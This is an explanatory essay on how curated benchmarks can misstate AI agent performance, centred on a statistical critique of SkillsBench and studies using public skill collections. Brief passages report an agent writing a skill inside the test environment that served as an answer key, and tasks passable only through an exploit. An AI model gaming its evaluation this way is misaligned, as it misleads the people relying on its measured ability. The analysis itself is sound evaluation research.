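# Curated benchmarks and real-world use: how selecting good tasks and good guidance can make AI agents look better than they are

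## What a benchmark score stands for and how selection moves it

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Researchers, developers and buyers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The result is usually a single percentage, and people tend to read it as a forecast of how well the agent will do the work they have in mind.

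The percentage alone can't support that forecast, because the benchmark is curated. Somebody chose and filtered the tasks, perhaps rewrote them, and decided which files and instructions the agent would get and what would count as success. Nobody has done this for the ecosystem, meaning the whole range of tasks, guidance, tools and users that agents meet in practice.

### From one attempt to a score

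A task to fix a software bug, for example, consists of the code, a written description of the bug and a criterion for success. The model can't open a file by itself, so it works inside a harness, which is software that gives the model its tools, manages its context (the text it has in view) and runs the actions it chooses. When the agent stops, a program called a verifier, usually a set of tests, marks the result as pass or fail. For a bug, the tests might check that the broken function now works and that nothing else has stopped working. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass.

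*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model can score differently in a different harness. Results also vary from run to run, so evaluators often give an agent several tries at each task. An agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), which matters to a user who needs it to work every day.

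A 76% pass rate describes how one model in one harness performed on one set of tasks, as scored by one verifier. It supports a wider claim only if the tasks are representative of the population the claim is about. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces the US standards agency's statistical guidance on AI evaluation, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error because the evaluator has to account for chance in which questions were included. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

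The word "similar" matters there. Wider margins of error account for chance in which tasks were drawn, but they don't correct for a selection rule, such as "keep only the clear tasks", that real users don't follow.

Few benchmarks draw their items at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available datasets. Its example of the harm is a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The individual questions are sound, but the exam's writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

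### Where selection enters

The people who contribute a benchmark's tasks make the first selection. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to a US government database of occupations. The tasks cluster in computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management and legal work are mostly digital too (88% and 70% by the paper's estimate), yet they make up 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples.

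Within a single field, the task writers' backgrounds also matter. The 42 experts behind the benchmark in *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) had a median of 11 years' experience, and just over half had worked at a Big Four firm. Such experts know what a well-formed request looks like, but their clients may not. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports a related narrowness in customer-service tasks. Task writers usually imagine a scenario first and then work out which tools the agent must call, so the benchmark covers only the tool combinations they happened to think of. When Keren and colleagues sampled the tool sequences first and wrote the scenarios afterwards, the number of distinct combinations more than doubled.

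Building benchmark tasks from real requests helps but doesn't remove the selection problem. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) notes that such tasks preserve real work objects, but that their coverage still depends on the data source and the filtering procedure.

The result also has to be gradable, preferably by a program. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the skew toward programming to benchmark builders favoring domains where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning over large archives of workplace documents with questions that each have a single numeric answer. This makes grading easy and exact, but it excludes memos, recommendations and summaries for managers who haven't read the file, a restriction Guo and colleagues openly accept. *TerminalWorld* (2026) raises a similar concern that tasks in command-line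 benchmarks often differ from developers' actual workflows, so high scores may not carry over to routine jobs.

Quality review narrows the set again. Anthropic advises that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a task, and that the description should make clear everything the grader checks. Its example is a task that asks for a script without naming a file path, while the tests look for the script at a particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Reviewers of *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, send ambiguous tasks back for redesign. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 555 submissions that reviewers of a command-line benchmark had closed without accepting. Many were tasks that agents fail, and the reasons for rejection included ambiguity, faulty verifiers and duplication. Each of these decisions is easy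 to defend, but together they remove half-specified requests, which are a large part of what users send.

Some builders also select tasks that separate good agents from bad ones. A task that every agent passes or every agent fails adds nothing to a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only tasks that 30–70% of past attempts solved. Under a simple statistical model, a task with pass rate p provides information proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest when half of attempts succeed. The filter cut the number of tasks by 44–70% and kept the rankings largely intact. But a subset built to rank agents is a poor guide to how often any of them will succeed. Across the paper's tests, the share of variation in full-benchmark scores that a subset could predict fell from 90% in the easiest setting to 54% in the hardest.

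Benchmark designers also choose which supporting material to give the agent. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) tested the effect of this choice in a controlled experiment. It rebuilt a pharmaceutical company from donated historical data and set eight tasks based on real events there. In one condition, the agent received only the files an expert had picked for the task, a median of nine. In the other, it received all the files the employee in that role could see, which numbered in the hundreds. Tasks, graders and computing budget stayed the same. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the expert's selection and 68.0% with the full set.

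The difference came from search, because agents found the evidence less often when it lay among everything else, but those that found it did about equally well in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%). There were only eight tasks, all from one company, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points, so its direction is more certain than its size. Swapping one expert's selection for the other's changed the pass rate by a further 6.6 points on average. Some of that is probably noise, because each agent had only two runs per selection and the experts had picked identical files for three of the eight tasks. The same issue arises with written procedures, as in SkillsBench, which pairs selected tasks with selected guidance.

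Finally, a person or a program has to judge whether the agent succeeded. Anthropic describes code-based graders as fast and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. In one flight-booking test, its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result, but the grader marked it as a failure. Graders can also accept work that a demanding colleague would send back. Validating the grader solves only part of the problem. Benchek and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found that it matched the majority vote of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. That is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria as experts would, but it doesn't show that the criteria include everything a client would object to.

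### Splitting the gap in two

Selection can make a benchmark score differ in two ways from the success rate in real use. The benchmark may contain a different mix of tasks, or its tasks may be easier than real tasks of the same type. A little algebra distinguishes these two effects.

Sort the tasks into types and number the types k. Let b_k be the share of type k in the benchmark and u_k its share in real use. Let p_k be the agent's success rate on that type in the benchmark and q_k its success rate on that type in use. The benchmark score is then the sum of b_k p_k, and success in use is the sum of u_k q_k. Now add and subtract the sum of u_k p_k, which is the score the agent would get if the benchmark had the real mix of tasks but kept its own conditions:

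$$\sum_k b_k p_k - \sum_k u_k q_k = \sum_k (b_k - u_k)\,p_k + \sum_k u_k\,(p_k - q_k)$$

The first sum on the right is the composition effect, the part of the gap that comes from the difference in task mix. The second is the rate effect, the part that comes from agents succeeding less often on the same type of task in real use.

Here is an invented example with two types of request.

| Type of request | Share of benchmark | Share of real use | Success in benchmark | Success in real use |
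|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Vague | 10% | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The benchmark score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%. Success in use is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%. The 30-point gap consists of a composition effect of (0.9 − 0.4) × 80 + (0.1 − 0.6) × 40 = 20 points and a rate effect of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 10 points. So two thirds of the gap would remain even if every request were as easy in use as its counterpart in the benchmark.

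Evelyn Kitagawa, a demographer at the University of Chicago, published the method in 1955 to answer questions such as how much of the difference between two populations' death rates comes from one being older. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain her formula and how it relates to a method economists use for wage gaps. Kitagawa's two-part version differs slightly from the one above. She weighted the difference in composition by the average of the two groups' rates, and the difference in rates by the average of their shares, so that neither group served as the standard. She also had a three-part version, with a separate term for the interaction between the two differences.

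In the example the choice makes no difference, because success drops by the same 10 points for both types. If success on vague requests in use were 20% instead, the gap would grow to 36 points, and the formula above would assign 20 to composition and 16 to rate. Using success rates from real use for the composition effect and shares from the benchmark for the rate effect would change the split to 25 and 11. Kitagawa's averages would give 22.5 and 13.5. All three splits are valid, but anyone who reports one has to state which it is.

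How the task types are defined matters more than how they are weighted. If the "vague" requests in real use are vaguer than those in the benchmark, the formula counts the loss as a rate effect, although sorting requests into finer types would shift some of it to the composition effect. If the benchmark contains no tasks of a type, there is no p_k to put in the formula. This is close to the situation for much of legal and management work.

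Even so, the split is useful for interpreting experiments. Hua and Lian held the tasks fixed, so their 8.7-point difference is entirely a rate effect. Reweighting the benchmark to match the real mix of tasks would correct a composition effect, but it would not have changed this difference. The new customer-service tasks from Keren and colleagues involve both effects. They require more varied combinations of tools, the simulated users are vaguer and less cooperative, and the database contains misleading records. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, fell from success rates of 0.82–0.94 on the original tasks to 0.28–0.61 on the new ones. We can't tell from those totals how much of the drop came from each effect. The drop is also not an estimate of what would happen in ordinary use, because Keren and colleagues made the tasks harder on purpose.

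### Ideal conditions and ordinary conditions

Curating a benchmark is not cheating. Medicine has faced the same problem for decades and accepts tests under both ideal and usual conditions as legitimate. In *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials*, the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967) argued that researchers were running trials without deciding which of two problems they wanted to solve. An explanatory trial tests whether a treatment acts as its designers suppose. A pragmatic trial helps a doctor choose between treatments for the patients who actually come in. A recent protocol for trials of skin antiseptics, *Effectiveness of Iodophor vs Chlorhexidine Solutions for Surgical Site Infections*, gives the explanatory question as "Can this intervention work under ideal conditions?" and the pragmatic one as "Does this intervention work under usual conditions?"

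A trial's design depends on its purpose. The James Lind Library's *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells an example from the 1967 paper, in which researchers compare radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy after 30 days of a drug meant to make the tumor more sensitive. If they want to know whether the drug sensitizes tumors, both groups should start radiotherapy on day 31, so that the drug is the only difference. If they want to know which treatment to offer, the group without the drug should start at once, because no doctor would make those patients wait a month without a reason. The purpose also affects whom researchers recruit. Explanatory trials often recruit people with more potential to respond and may exclude those who don't take their medicine reliably. Pragmatic trials recruit from the patients to whom the conclusions will apply, including the unreliable ones.

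A curated benchmark resembles an explanatory trial. If an agent fails a task with a contradictory description, the failure is weak evidence about its ability and doesn't help a developer improve the agent. Clear tasks, adequate files and a sound verifier remove causes of failure unrelated to the agent's ability. But it is a mistake to treat the result as an answer to the pragmatic question, for instance when deciding whether to hand a department's work to the agent.

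*What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* observes that actual trials fall somewhere between the two extremes. So do benchmarks, which can combine real documents with invented requests, or real requests with an artificial grader.

The comparison with medicine also suggests that claims about differences between agents are safer than claims about any one agent's score. A trial reports a difference between two groups of similarly selected patients, and a leaderboard compares agents on identical tasks. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored models separately on tasks from real-world records and on tasks adapted from existing benchmarks, and the models' rankings on the two sets were almost identical (a correlation of 0.99). Hua and Lian's three agents also kept the same order in both conditions, but the gaps between them changed. Claude Opus 5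 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full view of the company and by 7.7 with the experts' files. A buyer choosing between a better agent and a cheaper one needs to know the size of the gap as well as which agent ranks higher.

### When selection lowers the score

Selection can also make agents look worse than they would in use. Benchmark builders want room for progress, so they drop tasks that current models can already do. Guo and colleagues gave their candidate questions to a panel of three models and removed every question that all three answered correctly, which could only lower each model's score. GPT-5.5, one of the three, scored 54.7% on the finished set. An office that gave an agent such questions as they came up would also give it the easy ones. *HealthAgentBench* applies a milder filter and discards a category of tasks only when every agent passes every task in it.

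Broken tasks also lower the score. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* examined 125 tasks that every agent had failed and could certify only 78 as credible unsolved problems. Of the rest, 14 had a faulty reference solution, 8 ran into infrastructure limits, 4 could be passed only through an exploit, and 21 had never been shown to be solvable. In this case, stricter review would raise the score and make it more accurate.

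Tasks taken from real life can therefore be easier than benchmark tasks. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, the tasks adapted from benchmarks were harder than those from real-world records by 10.7 points on average.

Benchek and colleagues planned traps for the accounting benchmark's tasks and kept a register of every contradiction they had planted in the companies' files. These traps probably lower scores relative to everyday bookkeeping. The researchers also supplied the input files each task requires and wrote prompts that make the expected output clear. This probably raises scores, since a bookkeeper often has to notice that a document is missing and ask for it. The best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria, but we can't tell from that figure whether the traps or the complete files and clear prompts had the larger effect.

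## SkillsBench: selected tasks paired with selected guidance

A company that wants an agent to do a job its own way can write down the procedure for the agent to read. Developers call a package of such procedures a skill, and people share skills publicly. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million public skills by the end of April 2026, though some are probably duplicates because the count removed copies only within each source.

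Li and colleagues also built a benchmark to measure how much skills help. They ran the same agents on the same tasks with and without skills, and the pass rate was about 16 points higher with skills. But they selected both the tasks and the skills, and both selections favored a large benefit.

### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

The format comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), which compares writing a skill to writing an onboarding guide for a new hire. A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, a text file that opens with a name and a short description, followed by instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference documents.

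An agent may have many skills installed, and loading all of them would fill its context with text it doesn't need. The website of Agent Skills, the open standard that grew out of Anthropic's format, describes a three-stage process that avoids this. At startup, the agent sees only the name and description of each skill. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md. It then follows the instructions, opening other files or running scripts as needed.

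Anthropic's example is a skill for working with PDF files. The instructions for filling in forms are in a separate file, so an agent that only has to extract text never loads them. The skill also includes a script that lists the fields in a form, and the agent can run it without reading the script or the PDF into its context.

If a skill's description is vague, the agent may never open it. The instructions may be wrong or written for a slightly different problem, and the script may crash. How much skills help therefore depends heavily on which ones the agent has.

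### Building the benchmark

For the first version, published in February 2026, 105 contributors submitted 322 candidate tasks. Each submission included a written instruction, the data, a reference solution, a set of tests and a folder of skills. Automated checks confirmed that the reference solution passed every test and that a person had written the instruction. A leakage audit checked for skills that gave away the answer, for example by containing the task's file names, constants or expected outputs. Human reviewers then judged whether each task was realistic and its skills were sound, and ran agents on it with and without the skills. They accepted 86 tasks, and Li and colleagues evaluated agents on 84 of them.

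Each task runs under two conditions, with the same model, harness, data and tests. In one, the agent gets only the instruction. In the other, it also gets the task's folder of skills, but the instruction doesn't mention them, so the agent has to notice and open them itself. On its *SkillsBench v1.1* page, BenchFlow, which maintains the benchmark, calls the difference between the two pass rates the skill lift. Li and colleagues also tested some of the agents under a third condition, in which the agent wrote its own skills and then used them to do the task.

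The paired design is the benchmark's main strength, because subtracting the pass rate without skills from the pass rate with them measures the effect of the guidance, at least for these tasks and these skills. It doesn't show which part of a skill produces the effect, however. A skill adds both a procedure and more text to the context, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a control with irrelevant text of the same length.

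### Results in February and June

The February version tested seven combinations of model and harness in 7,308 runs. Agents passed 24.3% of the time without skills and 40.6% with them, a gain of 16.2 points before rounding.

The lift varied widely by domain, from 4.5 points in software engineering to 51.9 in healthcare. According to Evaluating Evals' *SkillsBench Review*, a critique based on the paper and its public code, the benchmark had 17 software engineering tasks but only two in healthcare, one about converting laboratory units and one about protein expression. Manufacturing had a lift of 41.9 points from three tasks. So the most striking figures in the February paper come from five tasks, and we can learn very little from them about what skills would do for a hospital or a factory.

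The pass rate was lower with skills than without them on 16 of the 84 tasks. Agents that wrote their own skills had an average pass rate 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills.

Li and colleagues released version 1.1 in June with newer models and a revised set of tasks.

| | February 2026 | Version 1.1 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 322 | 400 |
| Contributors | 105 | 142 |
| Tasks evaluated | 84 | 87 |
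| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Pass rate without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Pass rate with skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Skill lift | +16.2 points | +16.6 points |
| Tasks with a lower pass rate with skills | 16 | 13 |
| Effect of self-written skills | −1.3 points | −8.1 to −11.5 points |

The two lifts are very close, but the second experiment isn't a repeat of the first. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a later paper on improving skills automatically, compared version 1.1 with an earlier snapshot of 86 tasks. The two sets share 79 tasks, but some of those have new instructions, skills or software environments, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

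The domains changed as well. Version 1.1 has eight where the February version had eleven, and healthcare no longer has its own row.

| Domain (version 1.1) | Lift (points) | Without skills | With skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | +28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | +24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | +18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | +15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
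| Finance and economics | +14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
| Office and white-collar work | +12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | +11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | +9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

The range is much narrower now that no domain has fewer than five tasks. Li and colleagues think the remaining differences reflect how much of the relevant procedure the models already learned in training. That fits the low lifts in software engineering and mathematics. But each domain has 5 to 16 tasks, so I'd treat the order of the middle rows as uncertain.

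 The order matters less than the spread in any case.

The biggest gains come from tasks where a field has a standard method that agents don't use on their own. In one task, the agent has to identify flood risks from US streamflow records. Without skills, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and 1.9% of runs passed. With a skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and gave the function calls for it, 68.5% passed.

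Li and colleagues found that when skills did harm, the skills had often led the agent to follow a more elaborate procedure than the task needed, or to replace an approach that was already working. Some directed the agent to a tool it couldn't debug. The harm in version 1.1 is small, though. The largest drop on any task is 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, and chance alone could easily produce a drop of that size on a task that agents pass about half the time.

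### Skills that agents write for themselves

The result for self-written skills looks worse in version 1.1, but the procedure had changed. One session of the agent now writes the skills and a fresh session tries to use them. Li and colleagues audited a sample of the runs, and in 10 of the 12 from two of the three harnesses, the second session never opened the skills. In other runs, writing the skills took effort away from the task. Much of the deficit therefore comes from the setup, so it isn't good evidence that models write bad procedures.

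The audit's clearest success for self-written skills was on a task about fixing a web page whose layout jumps around. The agent with self-written skills passed every time, while the agent with the human-written skill never did. In the first session, the agent had written the skill inside the environment where the tests would run. The skill was effectively an answer key, because it listed the exact components at fault and every element that the tests check.

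Later work has superseded the finding that agents can't produce useful skills. *Skill∞* (2026) starts from a generic skill and optimizes it automatically. On SkillsBench, its agent passed 45.5% of the time with no skill, 42.9% with self-generated skills, 56.4% with human-written skills and 60.7% with the optimized ones. However, the optimized skills are specific to each task, so the 60.7% shows how well an agent can do with guidance fitted to a known task, not with a skill written for another purpose.

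### Later leaderboards

Newer models still benefit from the benchmark's skills. On November 19, the evaluation company Vals AI listed 36 combinations of model and harness on its *SkillsBench* leaderboard (2026). The ten gains from skills that it displayed ranged from 17.6 to 25.4 points, including those for recent models such as Gemini 3.7 Flash (+21.0) and Grok 4.6 (+17.6). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest score with skills, 69.8%, at $0.09 per test. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 61.6% at $4.52.

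The leaderboard also gives an idea of how precise these figures are. Li and colleagues measured a lift of 13.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the OpenHands harness, while Vals AI measured 21.2 points with the same model and harness. Both ran three trials per task. The lift for a single agent can evidently differ by several points between teams, so the average over many agents is more reliable.

### Guidance from the top quarter

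Li and colleagues scored public skills on a 12-point scale, with up to three points each for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples. Public skills averaged 6.2, with a standard deviation of 2.8. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1, about 1.4 standard deviations higher. The team deliberately took skills only from the top quarter, which it defined as a score of 9 or more.

Li and colleagues chose good skills to isolate the effect of procedural knowledge from differences in skill quality. With skills of mixed quality, a small lift could have meant either that agents are bad at following written procedures or that the procedures were bad. Explanatory trials use the same logic, and the choice is sound for that purpose. The researchers call their results an "optimistic scenario" and note that in real use the skills are worse and don't match the task as well.

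The difference between 6.2 and 10.1 can't be converted into points of lift because the scale measures how well a skill is written. It gives no points for correct advice or for fitting the task, so a clear, complete skill with good examples can still recommend the wrong method. The 6.2 may also be out of date. The average is the same in both versions of the paper, although the team's count of public skills grew from 47,150 to about two million between them.

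Another reason to expect less from public skills is that most of them contain no scripts. Li and colleagues downloaded 767,430 public skills and found that 59.9% consisted of a single file of instructions. One pattern they found in the ten tasks with the largest lifts was that the skill included a working script with well-chosen default settings.

This matters when a company is choosing which model to buy. Xiangyi Li, the paper's first author, announced version 1.1 in a post that onusoz (2026) copied, and argued there that skills can substitute for scale. His example was that GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of the time with skills, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 passed 45.7% without them. Skills account for 25.7 points of GLM 5.1's score. If a company's own skills helped half as much, GLM 5.1 would score about 45.6%, roughly the same as Claude Opus 4.8 without skills.

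### Tasks that reviewers kept because skills help

Another problem is that tasks were selected partly on the outcome the benchmark is meant to measure, which is how much skills help. The contributor checklist requires a task to be "significantly easier with Skills". The review criteria exclude tasks that agents can solve without procedural guidance, and Li and colleagues also discarded tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions.

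An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that across a large pool of tasks, the true lift from skills is normally distributed with a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 15, so skills help a lot on some tasks and do harm on others. Reviewers can't see the true lift, so they run each task a few times. The lift they measure is the true lift plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The measured lifts then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²) ≈ 18. The table shows what happens if reviewers keep only tasks above a certain measured lift.

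| Rule | Share of tasks kept | Average measured lift in the screening run | Average true lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Keep if measured lift is at least 0 | 61% | 16.4 | 12.9 |
| Keep if measured lift is at least 10 | 39% | 22.7 | 17.3 |

With the stricter rule, a pool in which skills add 5 points becomes a benchmark in which they seem to add 22.7. The exaggeration has two parts. Some tasks passed the screening because they got lucky, and their luck won't last. For a task with measured lift m, the best estimate of the true lift is

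$$5 + \frac{15^2}{15^2 + 10^2}\,(m - 5) \approx 5 + 0.69\,(m - 5)$$

so a task that showed 30 points in screening should be expected to show about 22 the next time. Running the kept tasks again would bring the average down from 22.7 to 17.3. No number of new runs would bring it down to 5, because the remaining 12.3 points are real. Skills truly do help more on the tasks that the reviewers kept. Those tasks just aren't typical of the pool.

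Version 1.1 largely avoids the first part, since it scores many tasks from earlier versions with fresh runs of newer models. The second part remains but is probably smaller than in the example, because the reviewers clearly didn't apply their rule strictly. Skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the original tasks, and GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness now passes 51.5% of the time without any skills. Measuring the effect would also require the measured lifts of the tasks that reviewers rejected.

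The ten tasks with the largest lifts in version 1.1 account for nearly half of the total lift across all 87. They gained 67.0 points on average, while the other 77 averaged about 10. Dropping the top ten would be as arbitrary as favoring them, but a user whose work doesn't resemble those tasks should expect a lift closer to 10 points than to the overall average of 16.6, even with skills of this quality.

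Newer benchmarks take this kind of selection further. *Skill-Venus* (2026), which tests whether agents can find useful skills, describes the gap between runs with and without skills on SkillsBench as relatively small. Its own benchmark has 250 tasks, and it keeps a candidate task only if at least one agent meets set conditions on how much the skills improve its score. This rule makes the lift large by construction, though it suits a test of skill search, since a task on which no skill helps can't distinguish a good search from a bad one. Requiring only one agent to qualify also makes chance results more likely, because each additional agent the builders try is another opportunity for a task to meet the conditions by luck.

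### Who wrote the skills

Li and colleagues state that contributors wrote the skills independently of the benchmark, drawing on public repositories or earlier experience in their field. They consider this essential because a skill written for a particular task could give away the answer.

Evaluating Evals examined the public code and reached a different conclusion. The contributor guide tells people to include a folder of skills in their submission, and for each skill file the reviewers examined, the task's author had added it. In one task, the agent has to compare hedge funds' holdings in two quarterly filings. The skill for this task includes a script with an example that compares the same two quarters, the second and third of 2025. The skill doesn't contain the answer, but it fits the task very closely. In version 1.1, no agent passed this task without skills, while 68.5% of runs passed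 with them.

The two accounts could both be true, since the person who uploads a file may have written it years before or copied it from somewhere else. But even if every skill had been written independently of its task, the pairing of the two might not be independent. A contributor who already has a good skill can design a task that suits it, and reviewers accept the task only if the contributor shows that it is much easier with the skill.

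Li and colleagues' own study of the ten most successful tasks supports this. Some of the skills specified the exact file format or stated the mathematical property that the tests check. Others had descriptions so specific to the task that the agent recognized them immediately. Li and colleagues present these features as good practice for skill writers, and they may well be for a company with one recurring task. But a skill from a stranger would match the tests that closely only by luck.

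The leakage audit checks whether skills contain answers, so it can't detect a skill that contains none but is still much better matched to the task than anything a user would find.

The agents also had little to search through, since each task's folder holds only a handful of skills, all meant for that task. According to Li's announcement, recent leading agents open them in 90–99% of runs, compared with roughly half for older setups. That is good evidence that agents now notice a relevant skill in a small folder, but little evidence that they can pick the right one from a library of thousands.

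Evaluating Evals proposes having one person write the task and another write the skill. The second person would get only a general description, such as "compare quarterly filings to identify changes in a fund's positions", and would have to write guidance for any task of that type.

### Who contributed, and what the tests could grade

Contributors who got one task accepted became co-authors of the paper. Evaluating Evals points out that this is a strong incentive for a graduate student and a weak one for a nurse or a lawyer. The February version had no legal tasks, although the contributor guide listed law as a priority.

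The grading rule narrowed the range of tasks further. Every task needs tests that a program can run, and an agent passes only if its output satisfies all of them. Evaluating Evals gives the example of a lawyer who proposes a task on whether a non-compete clause is enforceable. The reviewers would have to reject it because no program can check the answer. They would also have to reject comparisons of vendors' proposals and much other work that involves judgment. Some of the measured gain may also come from formatting, because agents with skills failed to follow the required output format far less often.

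The task categories only loosely match the supply of public skills, which Li and colleagues write that they mirror. Natural science makes up 16% of the tasks in version 1.1, while research, lifestyle, databases and blockchain together make up 6.9% of public skills. Natural science also has the largest lift, so including its 14 tasks raises the average, though not by much, from 14.3 points to 16.6. Reweighting the domains could correct for this.

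Evaluating Evals concludes that the 16.2-point lift "may be an upper bound". That is plausible for the tasks in the benchmark, since worse skills and harder searches should both reduce the lift. It's less clear for skills in general. The review suggests that skills might be most valuable in work that depends on judgment, which the tests exclude. If so, leaving it out could make the benchmark understate the average lift, which would counteract the inflation from its favorable choice of skills.

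The effect of the skills is easier to test than the effect of the missing tasks, because researchers can change the skills while keeping the tasks the same. Li and colleagues recommend doing this with skills that represent what is publicly available. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) ran such an experiment on the SkillsBench tasks with a collection of 34,000 skills.

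## The same agents with skills from public collections

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, by Yujian Liu, Jiabao Ji and colleagues, keeps SkillsBench's tasks and tests but changes where the skills come from. Its 34,198 public skills come from two websites that list skills and point to their code on GitHub. Liu and colleagues kept only skills with permissive licenses and removed duplicates and badly formatted ones. They ran three models on 84 tasks, three times per task in each condition.

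### From supplied skills to found skills

In the easiest condition, the agent gets the curated skills that SkillsBench supplies for the task and is told to load all of them. In the next, it decides for itself whether to load them, as in the original benchmark. Liu and colleagues then add public skills as distractors, so that the agent has five skills to choose from. In the fourth condition, the agent is given no skills and has to pick five by searching the whole collection, which still includes the curated ones. In the last and most realistic condition, Liu and colleagues remove the curated skills from the collection.

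| What the agent has | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, free choice | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills and distractors | 43.5% | – | 33.7% |
| Search of a collection that includes the curated skills | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
| Search of a collection without the curated skills | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
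| No skills | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

When the agents chose freely among the curated skills, the average gain across the three models was 14.7 points, close to the 16 points in SkillsBench's own results. With public skills alone, the average gain was 0.1 points.

Kimi and Qwen ended slightly below their baselines, but with 252 runs per model in each condition, those differences are too small to interpret. The standard error of the difference between two conditions would be about 4 points if the runs were independent, and it is somewhat smaller because both conditions use the same tasks. Claude's gain of 3.0 points and Kimi's loss of 2.0 are therefore both compatible with no effect. The drop from freely chosen curated skills to public ones is much larger, at 12 to 19 points depending on the model.

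Claude lost most of its improvement from skills before it had to search for any. Its pass rate fell by 11.9 points from the condition where it was forced to load the curated skills to the one with distractors, although the curated skills were available throughout. Claude saw their names and descriptions but often didn't open them. It loaded all the curated skills in 49% of runs when it could choose, and in 31% when there were distractors. Song and Wei (2026) also found that pass rates on SkillsBench fall steadily as the agent loads larger libraries of skills.

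Loading skills isn't enough by itself, though. When free to choose, Kimi opened at least one skill in 86% of runs, compared with 62% for Claude, but telling it to load every skill didn't change its pass rate. Qwen's results didn't decline at every step. They fell 9.6 points when it could choose which skills to load, then rose 2.1 points when distractors were added.

Searching causes a separate loss, because the right skill may never appear in the results. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of a task's curated skills that turn up among the top results. A single query using the task description put 47.0% of them in the top five. Recall rose to 65.5% with the best method, which let the agent try several queries, read the results and search again. Its search tool combined keywords, similarity of meaning and the full text of the skills. With only keyword search, the agent found 26.6%.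 *SkillRet* (2026), a large benchmark for skill search alone, likewise reports that even the strongest off-the-shelf search model had limited performance.

Without the curated skills, which are hard to replace, the agent has to adapt guidance written for another purpose. For a task about finding flood days at US river gauges, the curated skills include instructions for downloading the water levels, the exact web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Liu and colleagues consider this close to a full solution guide. A general hydrology skill is unlikely to contain all of it.

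Removing the curated skills from the collection lowered Kimi's pass rate by 13.7 points and Qwen's by 7.0, but Claude's by only 1.7. Claude's gain from skills was already small by then. It also opened a public skill in just 16% of runs, compared with 38% for Kimi and 55% for Qwen. Its 38.4% pass rate therefore mainly reflects runs in which it found some skills but worked without them. That is the right figure for someone deciding whether to connect Claude to a public collection, but it's weak evidence about how much the skills would help if Claude used them.

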